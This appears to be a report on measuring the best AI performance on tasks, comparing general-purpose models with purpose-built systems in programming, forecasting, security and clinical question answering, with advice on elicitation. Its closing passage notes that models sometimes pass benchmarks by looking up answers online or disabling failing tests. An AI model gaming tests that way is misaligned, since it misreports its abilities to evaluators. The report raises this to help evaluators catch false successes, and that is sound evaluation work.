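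Δ(M) = μ(M, built) − μ(M, plain),

where "built" means inside the purpose-built system and "plain" means without it. A newer model N, used plain, overtakes the older system when the improvement from M to N is larger than Δ(M). The builders can respond by putting N inside their system. If Δ(N) is still well above zero, they regain the lead. If it is close to zero, the new model has absorbed their work. In the invented legal example, the gain fell from 25 points to 10, so the newer model had absorbed only part of the company's work.

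Additions that make up for a weakness in the model, such as a routine for checking its own code, will probably become redundant first, because developers train each new model to do more of this unaided. Private data and live measurements should stay useful longer, because a more capable model still doesn't have them.

### Weather and chess

The most capable AI systems for hurricane forecasting and chess are purpose-built. AI weather models learn from decades of atmospheric records, and their inputs and outputs are numbers on a global grid. A language model has learned mostly from text and has no comparable representation of the atmosphere. A chess engine such as Stockfish examines millions of positions a second, while a language model that reasons in words can consider very few.

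Tool access makes it harder to compare a general-purpose model with a purpose-built system. A general-purpose model that can run code could start the chess engine Stockfish and play its moves, and the two together would be about as strong as Stockfish alone. This is a legitimate way to reach the best available performance, but it provides almost no evidence of how well the language model itself plays chess. An evaluator should therefore record which specialised programs the model was able to call.

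### Olympiad mathematics

In competition mathematics, general-purpose models overtook purpose-built systems within a year. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. They scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold. AlphaProof wrote its proofs in a formal language that a computer can check, so people had to translate the problems first. Some solutions took up to three days. In 2025 general reasoning models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points, enough for gold, working from the ordinary text of the problems and within the contestants' time limit.

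The silver result is now useful mainly as an example of how quickly a specialised system can lose its lead, though the example is imperfect. The problems change every year, so the scores of 28 and 35 come from different tests. Google DeepMind had also given its 2025 model a collection of worked solutions and some general advice on olympiad problems, which is a mild form of specialisation.

On harder mathematics, building a system around a general-purpose model has still helped. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested several AI systems on ten problems that had come up in mathematicians' own research. According to Scientific American, a system from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University scored highest, with six or seven out of ten. It was built around a ChatGPT model that could query a "council" of other models, including Claude and Gemini, when it got stuck. Some attempts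 cost almost $1,000 and still produced a wrong answer. The test dates from June 2026, and AI has improved at mathematics since then, so the score itself is a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

### Competitive programming

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how the company built and later replaced o1-ioi, a purpose-built system. OpenAI made o1-ioi by further training o1, a general reasoning model, on difficult programming problems. It then entered the system in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where contestants have ten hours to write programs that solve six problems and may submit up to 50 attempts per problem.

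OpenAI's engineers also wrote a routine for choosing what to submit. It split each problem into its separately scored parts and had the model generate 10,000 programs for each part. It ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, and grouped those that gave identical outputs. It then ranked the groups using a formula tuned on earlier olympiads.

OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general reasoning model, without this routine. o3 generated about 1,000 programs per problem, and OpenAI submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computing.

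| System | How it chose its submissions | Submissions per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-written routine | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computing spent | 50 | 395.64 |

The gold medal threshold was about 360. With 50 submissions, o1-ioi finished at the 49th percentile. It scored higher with 10,000 submissions, which shows that it had often written a better program and failed to pick it out. Choosing submissions at random scored 206 points lower than submitting 10,000, and the selection routine recovered 57 of those points, or 28 per cent.

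Part of o3's advantage came from checking some of its own work. When an answer was hard to verify, o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple and compared the two programs' outputs. This resembles part of what the engineers wrote by hand for o1-ioi, but o3 learned it through reinforcement learning.

Ratings on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests, show how much each addition to o1 helped. Plain o1 reached 1673. The further training raised that to 1807, a simple filter to discard programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the complete routine raised it to 2214. The filter accounts for 285 of the 541 points gained. An early version of o3 later reached 2724 with none of these additions.

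The newer general-purpose model, o3, clearly outperformed the specialised system, o1-ioi. It is less certain whether o3 made the specialisation redundant, because OpenAI reported no result for o3 using o1-ioi's routine. If o3 had scored higher with the routine than without it, the routine would still have been useful. The paper's results also don't separate the effect of specialisation from that of scale, since OpenAI gave o3 much more reinforcement learning than o1.

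Other developers have continued to build specialised systems. For the 2025 olympiad, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) used a routine with up to 50 rounds for each part of a problem. In each round, the model saw the judge's earlier verdicts and wrote 40 candidate programs. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) describes models that had extra training for contests and competed at a live IOI under the contestants' time and submission limits. It cautions that the findings may not apply beyond competitive programming. The hand-written routine of 2024 is obsolete, but a specialised system may well perform best in this domain again.

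### Forecasting

Entrants in forecasting tournaments estimate the probability of events, such as a company filing to go public by a certain date. Metaculus enters its own bots, each of which uses a general-purpose model with only one standard prompt and a news search. They compete with purpose-built bots from outside developers on the same questions, so the comparison is fair.

The plain bots used to do very well. One based on GPT-4o came fourth in the third quarter of 2024, and one based on o1 won in the first quarter of 2025. But Metaculus reports that in the spring 2026 tournament, which had 111 outside bots and 297 scored questions, none of the plain bots made the top ten for the first time, and only one made the top twenty.

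This is the reverse of what happened in competitive programming, most likely because more bot developers began using frontier models. In the first four tournaments, the choice of model explained more of a bot's performance than the scaffolding built around it, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. Differences in scaffolding began to show only by autumn 2025, when 34 of 39 developers who answered a survey were using a frontier model. Before that, a plain bot could win because it was competing with good scaffolds on weaker models. A larger field also pushes ranks down, so the fall in rank somewhat overstates the change.

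A tournament ranking mixes the effects of the model and the scaffold. Metaculus separated them for autumn 2025 by comparing the top five bots running GPT-5 with its own plain GPT-5 bot. The purpose-built bots led by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good scaffold is worth around nine months of progress, though the full range of leads corresponds to about six to twelve months. These five bots were picked as the best after the results were in, so a typical developer should expect a smaller gain.

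It's harder to say which parts of a scaffold produce the gain. Winners in autumn 2025 made a median of about 28 language-model calls per question, compared with 7 for other entrants, and 86 per cent of winners combined several forecasts. The developer of GreeneiBot2, which won in spring 2026, says it runs several research processes in parallel, including one that takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle the question. Metaculus reports this description but doesn't endorse any of it as the cause of the bot's success. That seems right, because nobody has removed the parts one by one to measure their effects.

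More recent but less rigorous evidence points to a smaller lead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put general-purpose models about six months behind the specialised forecasters in November 2026, but this is a writer's estimate, so it doesn't show that the lead has shrunk from nine months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that a purpose-built system from the company Cassi AI ranked first on ForecastBench, a separate benchmark, in July 2026, and that entries from xAI and Google DeepMind also matched expert human forecasters. The benchmark's rules allow tools, fine-tuning and combinations of models, so the xAI and Google DeepMind entries may not be plain general-purpose models.

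Which system is tested can change the conclusion about AI as a whole. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind a team of professional forecasters, a difference well within chance. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The top-ten result is a much better estimate of what AI can do.

### Penetration testing and the trap of separate tests

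Penetration testing means attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In a review of 81 papers on AI agents for this work, He and colleagues call an agent general-purpose if it isn't restricted to one kind of attack. But all such agents are purpose-built in the sense used here, since their developers designed them for security work.

The scores are far higher on tests that developers put together for their own line of work than on benchmarks that many teams share. On the developers' tests, one agent succeeded on 74.2 per cent of 67 targets and another on 37 of 40 simulated networks, or 92.5 per cent. The scores on shared benchmarks were 21.0 and 24.2 per cent on AutoPenBench and 15.0 per cent on Cybench.

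Agents scored 74 to 92 per cent on purpose-built tests and 15 to 24 per cent on other tests. The agents in both groups are of the same broad kind, so the gap doesn't show that specialised agents outperform general ones. The high and low scores also come mostly from different agents, on tasks of different difficulty. He and colleagues say that the two groups aren't directly comparable. They also suspect that purpose-built tests overstate what agents would achieve in practice, which is plausible, though the gap in scores can't prove it.

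Specialisation can still help, despite the low scores. One team fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3-32B, on 1,000 worked examples of penetration tests, and it scored 72.72 per cent on AutoPenBench, more than double its score before fine-tuning. AutoPenBench has only 33 tasks, so 72.72 per cent is 24 of them, and the gap between 21.0 and 24.2 per cent is about one task.

A purpose-built test can still support a sound comparison if both systems are run on it. The developers' system succeeded on 37 of the 40 simulated networks, while the strongest agent without their special design succeeded on 3. The developers chose the networks, which may favour their design, but test difficulty cannot explain the difference because it was the same for both systems.

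Comparing scores from separate tests can mislead even when the tests share a name and a scale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* gives GPT-5.2 a Codeforces rating of 2590, below the 2724 that OpenAI reported for the much older o3. OpenAI used contests from December 2023 and 2024, while the GPT-5.2 rating comes from contests in 2025, so the two ratings don't show that o3 was the better programmer.

### Which systems to test

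To estimate the ceiling, an evaluator should test the best general-purpose model and the best purpose-built system on the same tasks, with the same budget and graders. The tasks should be newer than both systems. This is especially important for purpose-built systems, whose developers may have trained them on published solutions to the competitions used in the benchmark.

Average rankings are a poor way to pick the candidates. In *Lost in Aggregation*, Tschalzev, Lüdtke and colleagues (2026) compared 27 models for tabular data on 51 datasets. Nine of the models beat all the others by a statistically significant margin on at least one dataset, and some of those nine did badly on many other datasets. The researchers also added a hypothetical model to the rankings. It ranked first overall on the main measure when it came sixth on every dataset, but it missed the top ten on four of the five measures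 when it came first on more than half of the datasets and last on the rest. The model that leads on similar tasks therefore belongs on the shortlist even if its overall rank is mediocre.

The two systems may also succeed on different tasks. Suppose that on 100 tasks the general-purpose model solves 62, the purpose-built system solves 66, and both solve 51. The better system solves 66, but together they solve 77. If a user can tell in advance which system suits which task, the highest achievable score lies between 66 and 77. It's unlikely to reach 77, because some of the tasks that only one system solved will have been solved by luck.

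Sometimes there is money for only one system. The choice then depends on the age of the model inside the purpose-built one. If that model is L months behind the frontier and plain models improve by r points a month, the purpose-built system should still be ahead when

Δ > r × L.

Using the forecasting figures, a scaffold that adds 8 points to a four-month-old model should put it 8 − 0.9 × 4 = 4.4 points ahead of the newest plain model, where 0.9 is the number of points plain models gain per month. A year-old model with the same scaffold would be almost 3 points behind. This assumes steady progress, and few domains have measurements of both the scaffold's benefit and the rate of progress, but even a rough guess is better than assuming that either general-purpose models or purpose-built systems always win.

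To measure what specialisation adds, an evaluator has to run the same underlying model with and without the rest of the system. Adding the parts one at a time, as OpenAI did on Codeforces, helps separate their effects, but the gain attributed to each part depends on the order in which they are added. The filter added 285 points to a model that already had the extra training, and might have added more or less to one without that training. Repeating the comparison on a newer model shows whether the gain is shrinking, and that result was missing for o3.

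Companies don't always disclose which model a product uses, and few let outsiders replace it. When the model is unknown, an evaluator can test the two or three most likely models on their own and report the product's gain over them as a range. If the product beats all of them, specialisation has probably added something. If it beats only the oldest, its advantage may come entirely from using a newer model.

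### When nobody has built a system for the task

Many tasks have no purpose-built system to test. A high score from an unadapted model still shows that AI can do the task, but a low score is evidence only about unadapted models. An evaluator who reports a low score should state this limit and estimate how much adaptation could raise the score.

Gains elsewhere give a first idea of the size. In each of these cases, developers adapted a model and compared it with the same model before the change:

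| Model and test | Before | After | What the developers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 on Codeforces | 1673 | 2214 | Training and a selection routine |
| Qwen3-32B on AutoPenBench | Under 36.4% | 72.7% | Training on worked examples |
| GPT-4o on a set of security puzzles | 39 solved | 73 solved | Retrieval of relevant knowledge and a place to run code |
| gpt-oss-120b on past forecasting questions | 38.6 | 45.8 | Reinforcement learning |

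The results in the table can't be sensibly averaged because their units differ. The table also over-represents successful adaptations, because developers seldom publish the ones that failed. Most of the underlying models are old or small, with more weaknesses to fix than a current frontier model has. The table shows that adaptation can more than double a score but can also add much less, a range too wide to estimate the gain in a particular case.

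Reading a plain model's failures helps estimate how much a purpose-built system could add. Suppose the model solves 40 of 100 tasks. In 24 of the 60 failures, it lacked a document that a search tool could have supplied. In another 12, it produced the right answer on one of several attempts but submitted a different one. The remaining 24 show no sign of a workable approach. Better search and selection could then raise the score to at most 76, if they fixed all of the first 36 failures and caused no new ones. In practice, selection routines fall well short of that. The one in o1-ioi recovered 28 per cent of the available points, and at that rate selection would add about 3 tasks instead of 12.

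A quick pilot gives better evidence than either estimate. The evaluator can add a search tool and a simple filter, then rerun the model on tasks that weren't used to set them up. If a few days' work raises the score from 40 to 55, a specialist team could probably raise it further. If the score stays at 40, the remaining option is further training, which requires good examples or a reliable way to grade attempts. Where the domain has neither, a much better purpose-built system is unlikely to appear soon, and the plain model's score is a better estimate of the best AI can currently do.

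## A worked case: clinical AI tools against general-purpose models

Many doctors already use AI systems built for medicine. OpenEvidence answers clinical questions with references to the medical literature and is free to verified clinicians in the United States. UpToDate Expert AI answers similar questions using UpToDate, a reference work for doctors. Both rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and passes them to a language model along with the question. Neither company has disclosed which model its tool uses.

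In June 2026, two studies compared tools of this kind with leading general-purpose models. The general models did better in one, and OpenEvidence did better in the other.

### The Nature Medicine study

*General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks* appeared in Nature Medicine on 12 June. Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues, most of them at NYU Langone Health in New York, compared both clinical tools with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They used 500 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, which follows the style of the US medical licensing exam. Another 500 questions came from HealthBench, in which a grader checks written answers against criteria set by physicians. The last 100 were queries clinicians had typed into the hospital's secure version of GPT while at work.

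The MedQA and HealthBench scores below come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The scores for the real queries come from the *Peer Review File*, which contains the reviewers' reports and the team's replies.

| System | MedQA (% correct) | HealthBench (out of 100) | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
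| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

Google AI Overview is the summary that Google shows above its search results. The team included it because clinicians come across it anyway. It did about as well as the two clinical tools.

The general models led on all three tests, but the margins varied widely. Claude's lead over OpenEvidence on MedQA was 3 questions out of 500. The largest gap was on HealthBench, where the grading is also the most doubtful.

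An earlier version of the study shows how much the grading matters. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used GPT-4.1 as the only HealthBench grader. OpenEvidence scored 74.3 in that preprint and UpToDate 75.2. The published paper regraded the same answers from both tools, and their scores fell to 62.6 and 61.3. GPT's lead over OpenEvidence changed much less, from 22.7 points to 25.4, so the gap is more trustworthy than either score.

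Reusing the old answers also meant comparing systems of different ages. The clinical tools had answered the MedQA and HealthBench questions between September and November 2025, while the general models in the published paper answered in February 2026. The age difference doesn't explain the general models' lead, because the preprint compared systems closer in age and GPT-5 still beat OpenEvidence on MedQA by 96.2 per cent to 89.6. But it makes the published gaps on those two tests harder to interpret. For the real queries, the team collected new answers from both tools in February.

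### The reviewers' objections

The reviewers of the first draft objected that OpenAI had developed HealthBench, that an OpenAI model had graded the answers and that another OpenAI model had scored highest. Both benchmarks are public, so any of the models might have been trained on them. The team had also typed questions for the clinical tools into a web page but sent questions to the general models through an API, an interface for software developers. Hidden instructions or length limits on the web page could therefore have affected only the clinical tools. One reviewer added that two tools and three models were too few to support conclusions about whole categories.

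In reply, the team dropped its comparison of categories and replaced GPT-4.1 with a panel of three graders: GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were also among the models being tested, so each helped grade its own answers. The team kept using the web page because the clinical tools had no public API. When a reviewer suggested matching the length or format of the answers, the team declined, arguing that layout is part of what clinicians get from a product. This is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product, but it makes the scores less useful for measuring the systems' knowledge.

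The most important change was the test on real queries, which the team added after a reviewer and the editor asked for blinded assessment by clinicians. One reviewer later said this test should be the main evidence, and the team agreed. No model could have trained on the queries, because the hospital had never published them. Twelve clinicians took part, with three scoring each answer for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity without knowing which system had written it.

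All 12 raters ranked the general models above the clinical tools, but they agreed much less about individual answers. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.10 and 0.20, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The averages are more reliable than this low agreement suggests, because each is based on about 300 sets of ratings.

OpenEvidence did worst on clarity, with 2.84. If the overall score is a plain average of the four ratings, it averaged about 3.37 on the other three. Even with a clarity score of 3.37, it would have ranked below all three general models, so poor presentation explains only part of its deficit. UpToDate refused to answer 19 per cent of the queries, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for OpenEvidence and the general models. A refusal may come from a developer's caution rather than a lack of knowledge, so UpToDate's result is a poor guide to the most it can do. The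 systems did not differ significantly in how often they produced harmful content or invented facts.

### The OpenEvidence queries

In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked physicians to choose between answers instead of scoring each one separately. They took 620 questions that physicians had sent to OpenEvidence in a single week of June 2026 and put them to OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each question, a physician in the relevant specialty compared two answers without knowing which systems had written them. In total, 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons. The main analysis covers the physicians who saw only the text of the answers. The others also saw citations.

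The measure is the win difference:

win difference = (wins − losses) / comparisons.

Suppose doctors prefer one system's answer in 45 of 100 comparisons, the other system's in 20, and call the remaining 35 about equal. The first system's win difference is 45 minus 20, or +25 percentage points. Feng and colleagues averaged each system's win differences against the three others, giving each opponent equal weight.

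| System | Accuracy | Accuracy, counting only "much better" | Clinical utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +9.6 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | +2.8 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +0.2 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −12.6 | −19.4 |

Win difference compares each system with the other three, so OpenEvidence's +24.7 doesn't mean it was right 24.7 points more often. Every win for one system is a loss for another, so each column adds up to zero, and adding a much worse fifth system would have raised all four figures. Claude and Gemini are near zero on accuracy because they did better than GPT-5.5, worse than OpenEvidence and about as well as each other. The measure can rank systems, but it can't show how many answers were correct or how close any system came to the best it could do.

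Most of the preferences were mild. When only "much better" counts as a win, OpenEvidence's lead over Claude on accuracy shrinks from 26.2 points to 6.8. In the accuracy comparisons with GPT-5.5, doctors preferred OpenEvidence in 45.0 per cent, preferred GPT-5.5 in 14.7 per cent, and saw no difference in about 40 per cent.

OpenEvidence's largest lead in the main analysis, 38.8 points, was on source quality, even though these doctors saw no citations. They could judge sources only from those mentioned in the text or from a general impression of the answer. The five ratings probably reflect, in part, one overall preference, so OpenEvidence's lead on all five is weaker confirmation than five separate tests would be.

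OpenEvidence's lead on accuracy held up in several checks. Answer length mattered a lot for GPT-5.5, which gave the shorter answer in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons. But OpenEvidence had a positive win difference even when its answer was shorter. Doctors without an OpenEvidence account also favoured it, by 22.6 points, compared with 33.8 points among account holders.

The weakest part of the study is how it recruited the doctors. OpenEvidence helped to plan the data collection, carried it out and paid the doctors. It emailed 12,000 doctors, of whom 149 (1.2 per cent) completed the evaluation. Those who like OpenEvidence's style of answer may have been more willing to take part, though a low completion rate doesn't by itself favour one system in a blinded comparison. None of the researchers is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical plan in advance, and the statistician didn't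 know which system was which.

Feng and colleagues gave the general models each question directly, with little clinical prompting, and say that tuning the prompt to each model might have improved the answers. They want readers to treat the result as a comparison of what clinicians would encounter, "rather than as a ceiling on the underlying models' capabilities". OpenEvidence had spent years adapting its product to these users, so the result is good evidence that such work helps, but very weak evidence that a general model couldn't do as well with more effort.

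### Comparing the two designs

| | Nature Medicine study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of real questions | 100 from NYU Langone's GPT | 620 from OpenEvidence |
| Raters | 12 clinicians, with no known matching by specialty | 149 physicians, matched by specialty |
| Scoring | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Web page, February 2026 for real queries | API, June 2026 |
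| Set-up of general models | API, web search on | API, web search on, little clinical prompting |
| Contamination | Possible on MedQA and HealthBench, very unlikely on real queries | Unlikely for general models, though OpenEvidence had received the original questions |
| Interests | Oermann has consulted for Google | OpenEvidence collected the data and paid the raters |

In both studies, the real questions came from one kind of system, and that kind performed better. This may be because doctors send different questions to different tools. In *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026), Adam Rodman, a physician who uses both kinds, says he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes difficult cases to a general model. Developers also improve their products using the questions their own users ask.

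The source of the questions can't fully explain the studies' different results, because both also used HealthBench. OpenEvidence trailed every general model on it in the Nature Medicine study, but led them all when Feng and colleagues had physicians compare answers to 187 HealthBench questions. Its win difference on accuracy for those questions was 14.1 points, compared with 24.7 for questions from its own users. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage from using its own users' questions might be around 10 points or zero.

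Newer general models don't explain the reversal either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was tested in both studies. It came first on the real queries in one and lost to OpenEvidence in the other. OpenEvidence may have improved between February and June, but it has no public version numbers, so nobody can now run the February system on the June questions. *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of 11 early studies, lists the tool's constant updating as one reason the studies' results are hard to compare.

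Bias among AI graders could distort the size of the gaps in the Nature Medicine study's HealthBench results, but it probably doesn't explain why OpenEvidence came near the bottom. Feng and colleagues tested something close to this explanation by having GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude judge the same pairs of answers as the physicians. GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, and the three judges' combined rankings had almost no correlation with the physicians' rankings. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

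That leaves the scoring method and the changes to OpenEvidence as the most likely causes of the difference on HealthBench, with the choice of questions adding to the difference on real queries. Scoring against a fixed list of criteria favors answers that cover everything on the list, while a specialist comparing two answers may prefer the one that gets the important point right. Nobody has applied both methods to the same answers from these systems.

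### The companies' complaints

OpenEvidence, which investors valued at $12 billion earlier in 2026, wrote to Nature Medicine to demand a retraction and a public apology, accusing the team of a "massive undisclosed conflict of interest". Spichak reports that the company claims the researchers had asked for access to its API to power a competing medical AI, and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team stands by the results and had disclosed its interests as the hospital and the journal require. The preprint lists Oermann's consulting work for Google, whose Gemini came first on two of the three tests.

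OpenEvidence's objection to the public benchmarks is sound, since the general models may well have seen the questions, but it doesn't apply to the real queries. Vishwanath and colleagues also point out that the company had advertised a perfect score on the US licensing exam, so it can hardly dismiss exam questions as irrelevant to its product. Wolters Kluwer, the company behind UpToDate, made the stronger complaint that nobody could reproduce the sample. Vishwanath's team published its scoring rubric and some example queries but not the full set, whereas Feng and colleagues released all their questions, answers and ratings.

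Both companies have a stake in the outcome. A month before the dispute, Wolters Kluwer (2026) announced that UpToDate Expert AI had achieved 99.9 per cent "clinical alignment" on criteria in its own evaluation framework. Outsiders can't compare that figure with either study. The conflict-of-interest claims are a reason to look harder at the choice of questions and raters, but they don't show which result is wrong.

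### Separating specialisation from the model

Neither study can show what medical specialisation adds. That requires comparing versions of the same underlying model with and without the specialisation, and the models inside the clinical tools are unknown. Google's MedGemma allows this comparison because it is Gemma 3, a general-purpose model, trained further on medical text and images. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (Sellergren, Kazemzadeh and colleagues, 2026) compares MedGemma with Gemma 3 models of the same size.

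| Size and test | Gemma 3 | MedGemma | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, MedQA | 52.4 | 64.1 | 11.7 |
| 4 billion parameters, MedXpertQA text | 11.6 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| 27 billion parameters, MedQA | 74.9 | 86.2 | 11.3 |
| 27 billion parameters, MedXpertQA text | 15.7 | 25.7 | 10.0 |

MedGemma's training data included other questions from MedQA but nothing from MedXpertQA, so MedXpertQA is the better test of general medical ability. The smaller MedGemma model gained little over Gemma 3 on it. The larger one gained 10 points, but it used extra computation when answering, and Sellergren and colleagues don't state that Gemma 3 did too. Some of the 10 points may therefore come from the extra computation.

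On text questions, model size mattered more than medical specialisation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger general model from 2025, scored 93.9 on MedQA and 43.1 on MedXpertQA. But MedGemma did better on some medical images. On a chest X-ray dataset it had not trained on, its larger version scored 49.9, compared with 26.2 for Gemma 3 and 37.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An evaluator who tested only large general models in 2025 would have come close to the best AI performance on written questions but underestimated it on these X-rays.

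Cardenal-Antolin, Fellay and colleagues (2026) provide a check from outside Google in *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*. They put 63 open-ended questions about HIV to ten models and had GPT-4o score the answers from 0 to 5. MedGemma scored higher than Gemma 3 on both reasoning (3.87 against 3.51) and knowledge (4.38 against 3.94). Two other medical models, Meditron 3 and Med42 v2, scored lower than Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a general model, came first overall.

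Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues warn against concluding from the full ranking that medical training doesn't help, because the models also differ in generation, scale of training and general capability.

Both clinical tools depend on retrieval, which can raise or lower their scores depending on what it finds. The researchers also gave MedGemma and a small Llama model excerpts from HIV guidelines, which slightly lowered the models' scores for comprehension, reasoning and knowledge. Often the excerpts didn't contain the answer, and the models sometimes discussed the excerpts instead of the question. After the researchers removed questions for which a model had said the guidelines were insufficient, retrieval helped the Llama model on the harder questions but still hurt it on the easy ones. Wang and Chen's large gains from PubMed abstracts came on questions written from published reviews, where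 a relevant abstract was much more likely to exist.

The argument over specialising AI models for medicine dates back at least to 2023, when Nori and colleagues at Microsoft published *Can generalist foundation models outcompete special-purpose tuning?* Using a prompting method called Medprompt and no further training, they got GPT-4, a general-purpose model, to score higher on MedQA than Med-PaLM 2, which Google had tuned for medicine. However, the two systems had different underlying models, and Medprompt gave GPT-4 worked examples from medical exam questions, so GPT-4 also had some specialised help. Both models are now far behind the frontier.

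### What a deciding study would hold fixed

As an inexpensive first step, researchers could have a new group of specialists score the answers that Feng and colleagues released. The specialists would see the original questions and score each answer separately, using the rubric from the Nature Medicine study. If OpenEvidence still came first, the scoring method would be an unlikely cause of the disagreement between the two studies. If it fell behind, the studies would mostly be measuring different things.

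A full study would take equal numbers of questions from OpenEvidence, a hospital's general chatbot and a source tied to neither, such as a hospital library that takes questions from doctors, and would report the results for each group separately. All the systems would answer in the same week, through the same type of interface, and the researchers would keep every answer. An independent organisation would recruit the raters and match them to questions by specialty. The raters would compare answers side by side and also mark factual errors, since a preference alone can't show that an answer is right.

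Such a study needn't be much larger than the existing ones if it compares only one clinical tool with one general model. Suppose the better system wins 42 per cent of comparisons and loses 18 per cent. With 400 comparisons, the earlier formula for paired results gives a 95 per cent interval of about 7 points either side of the 24-point difference. The interval would be somewhat wider if the same doctors rated many questions. Using three sources of questions, with 400 comparisons for each, would take 1,200 comparisons, about as many as Feng and colleagues collected on real queries.

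This would establish which product gives better answers to which questions. To isolate the effect of specialisation, the researchers would also need OpenEvidence's permission to test its underlying model on its own, with carefully prepared prompts. Without the company's cooperation, comparing MedGemma with Gemma 3 still gives better evidence of the effect of medical training, though it doesn't measure how much OpenEvidence's engineering adds.

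## Getting the tested system's best performance

Feng and colleagues didn't measure how much better the general-purpose models might have done with tuned prompts. An evaluator finds that out through elicitation.

Two organisations have published instructions for getting the best performance from a tested system. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, summarises its checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote guidelines in 2024 for measuring what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work. METR calls its recommendations reasoned guesses because it had not yet run a full evaluation using them.

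### The pilot run

The evaluator first divides the tasks into three sets that don't overlap, to guard against overfitting. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests 2 to 5 tasks for a first look, 70 to 80 per cent for tuning, and 20 to 30 per cent for the final run.

Using a large share of the tasks for tuning also leaves few for the final run. If only 50 of 200 tasks are in the final set, a score of 60 per cent has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 14 points either side. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb, because the number of tuning tasks matters more than their share. If 60 tuning tasks are enough to show the common failures, the evaluator can keep 136 for the final run and narrow the interval to about 8 points either side.

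The pilot runs the model with default settings on the first handful of tasks to catch crashes and missing tools before they waste money on a full run. The evaluator then runs the same set-up on the tuning tasks to get a starting score for measuring later gains, and compares that score with the developer's published one. Providers sometimes serve a compressed version of a model or one that can take in less text, and an unexplained shortfall from the published score may be the only sign. The Network suggests making this comparison on the first handful of tasks, but five tasks can reveal only a large fault.

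### Reading the transcripts

A transcript is the record of everything the model received, wrote and did during a run. Reading transcripts helps evaluators avoid mistaking a fault in the test for a limit of the model. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends paying particular attention to the model's written reasoning, which often shows what it is about to do.

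METR sorts failures into three kinds, each with its own treatment:

| Kind of failure | Example | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The software cuts off the instructions, or the model waits for approval from a user who doesn't exist | Repairs it, even during the final run |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Tries to fix it on the tuning tasks, then counts what remains as failure |
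| Trade-off | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | Chooses either treatment |

Spurious failures are hard to distinguish from real ones. METR counts a behavioural failure as spurious if an attentive person with no knowledge of the field could spot and correct it, and if it keeps recurring in the same direction. A model that always underestimates how hard tasks are meets this test, but one that sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates doesn't.

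Grading errors can lower a system's score. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 78 per cent under automatic grading. According to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the score rose to 95 per cent after the benchmark's developers corrected eight tasks by hand and removed one that nobody could reproduce any more. They built the benchmark when the best agents scored around 20 per cent, and many of the errors came to light only when a stronger agent solved tasks in ways they hadn't expected.

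Evaluators need to read successful runs too, because models sometimes pass by finding a benchmark's answers online or disabling a test that their program fails. An evaluator who reads only the failed runs will correct the wrongful failures but miss these false successes, so the score will be too high.

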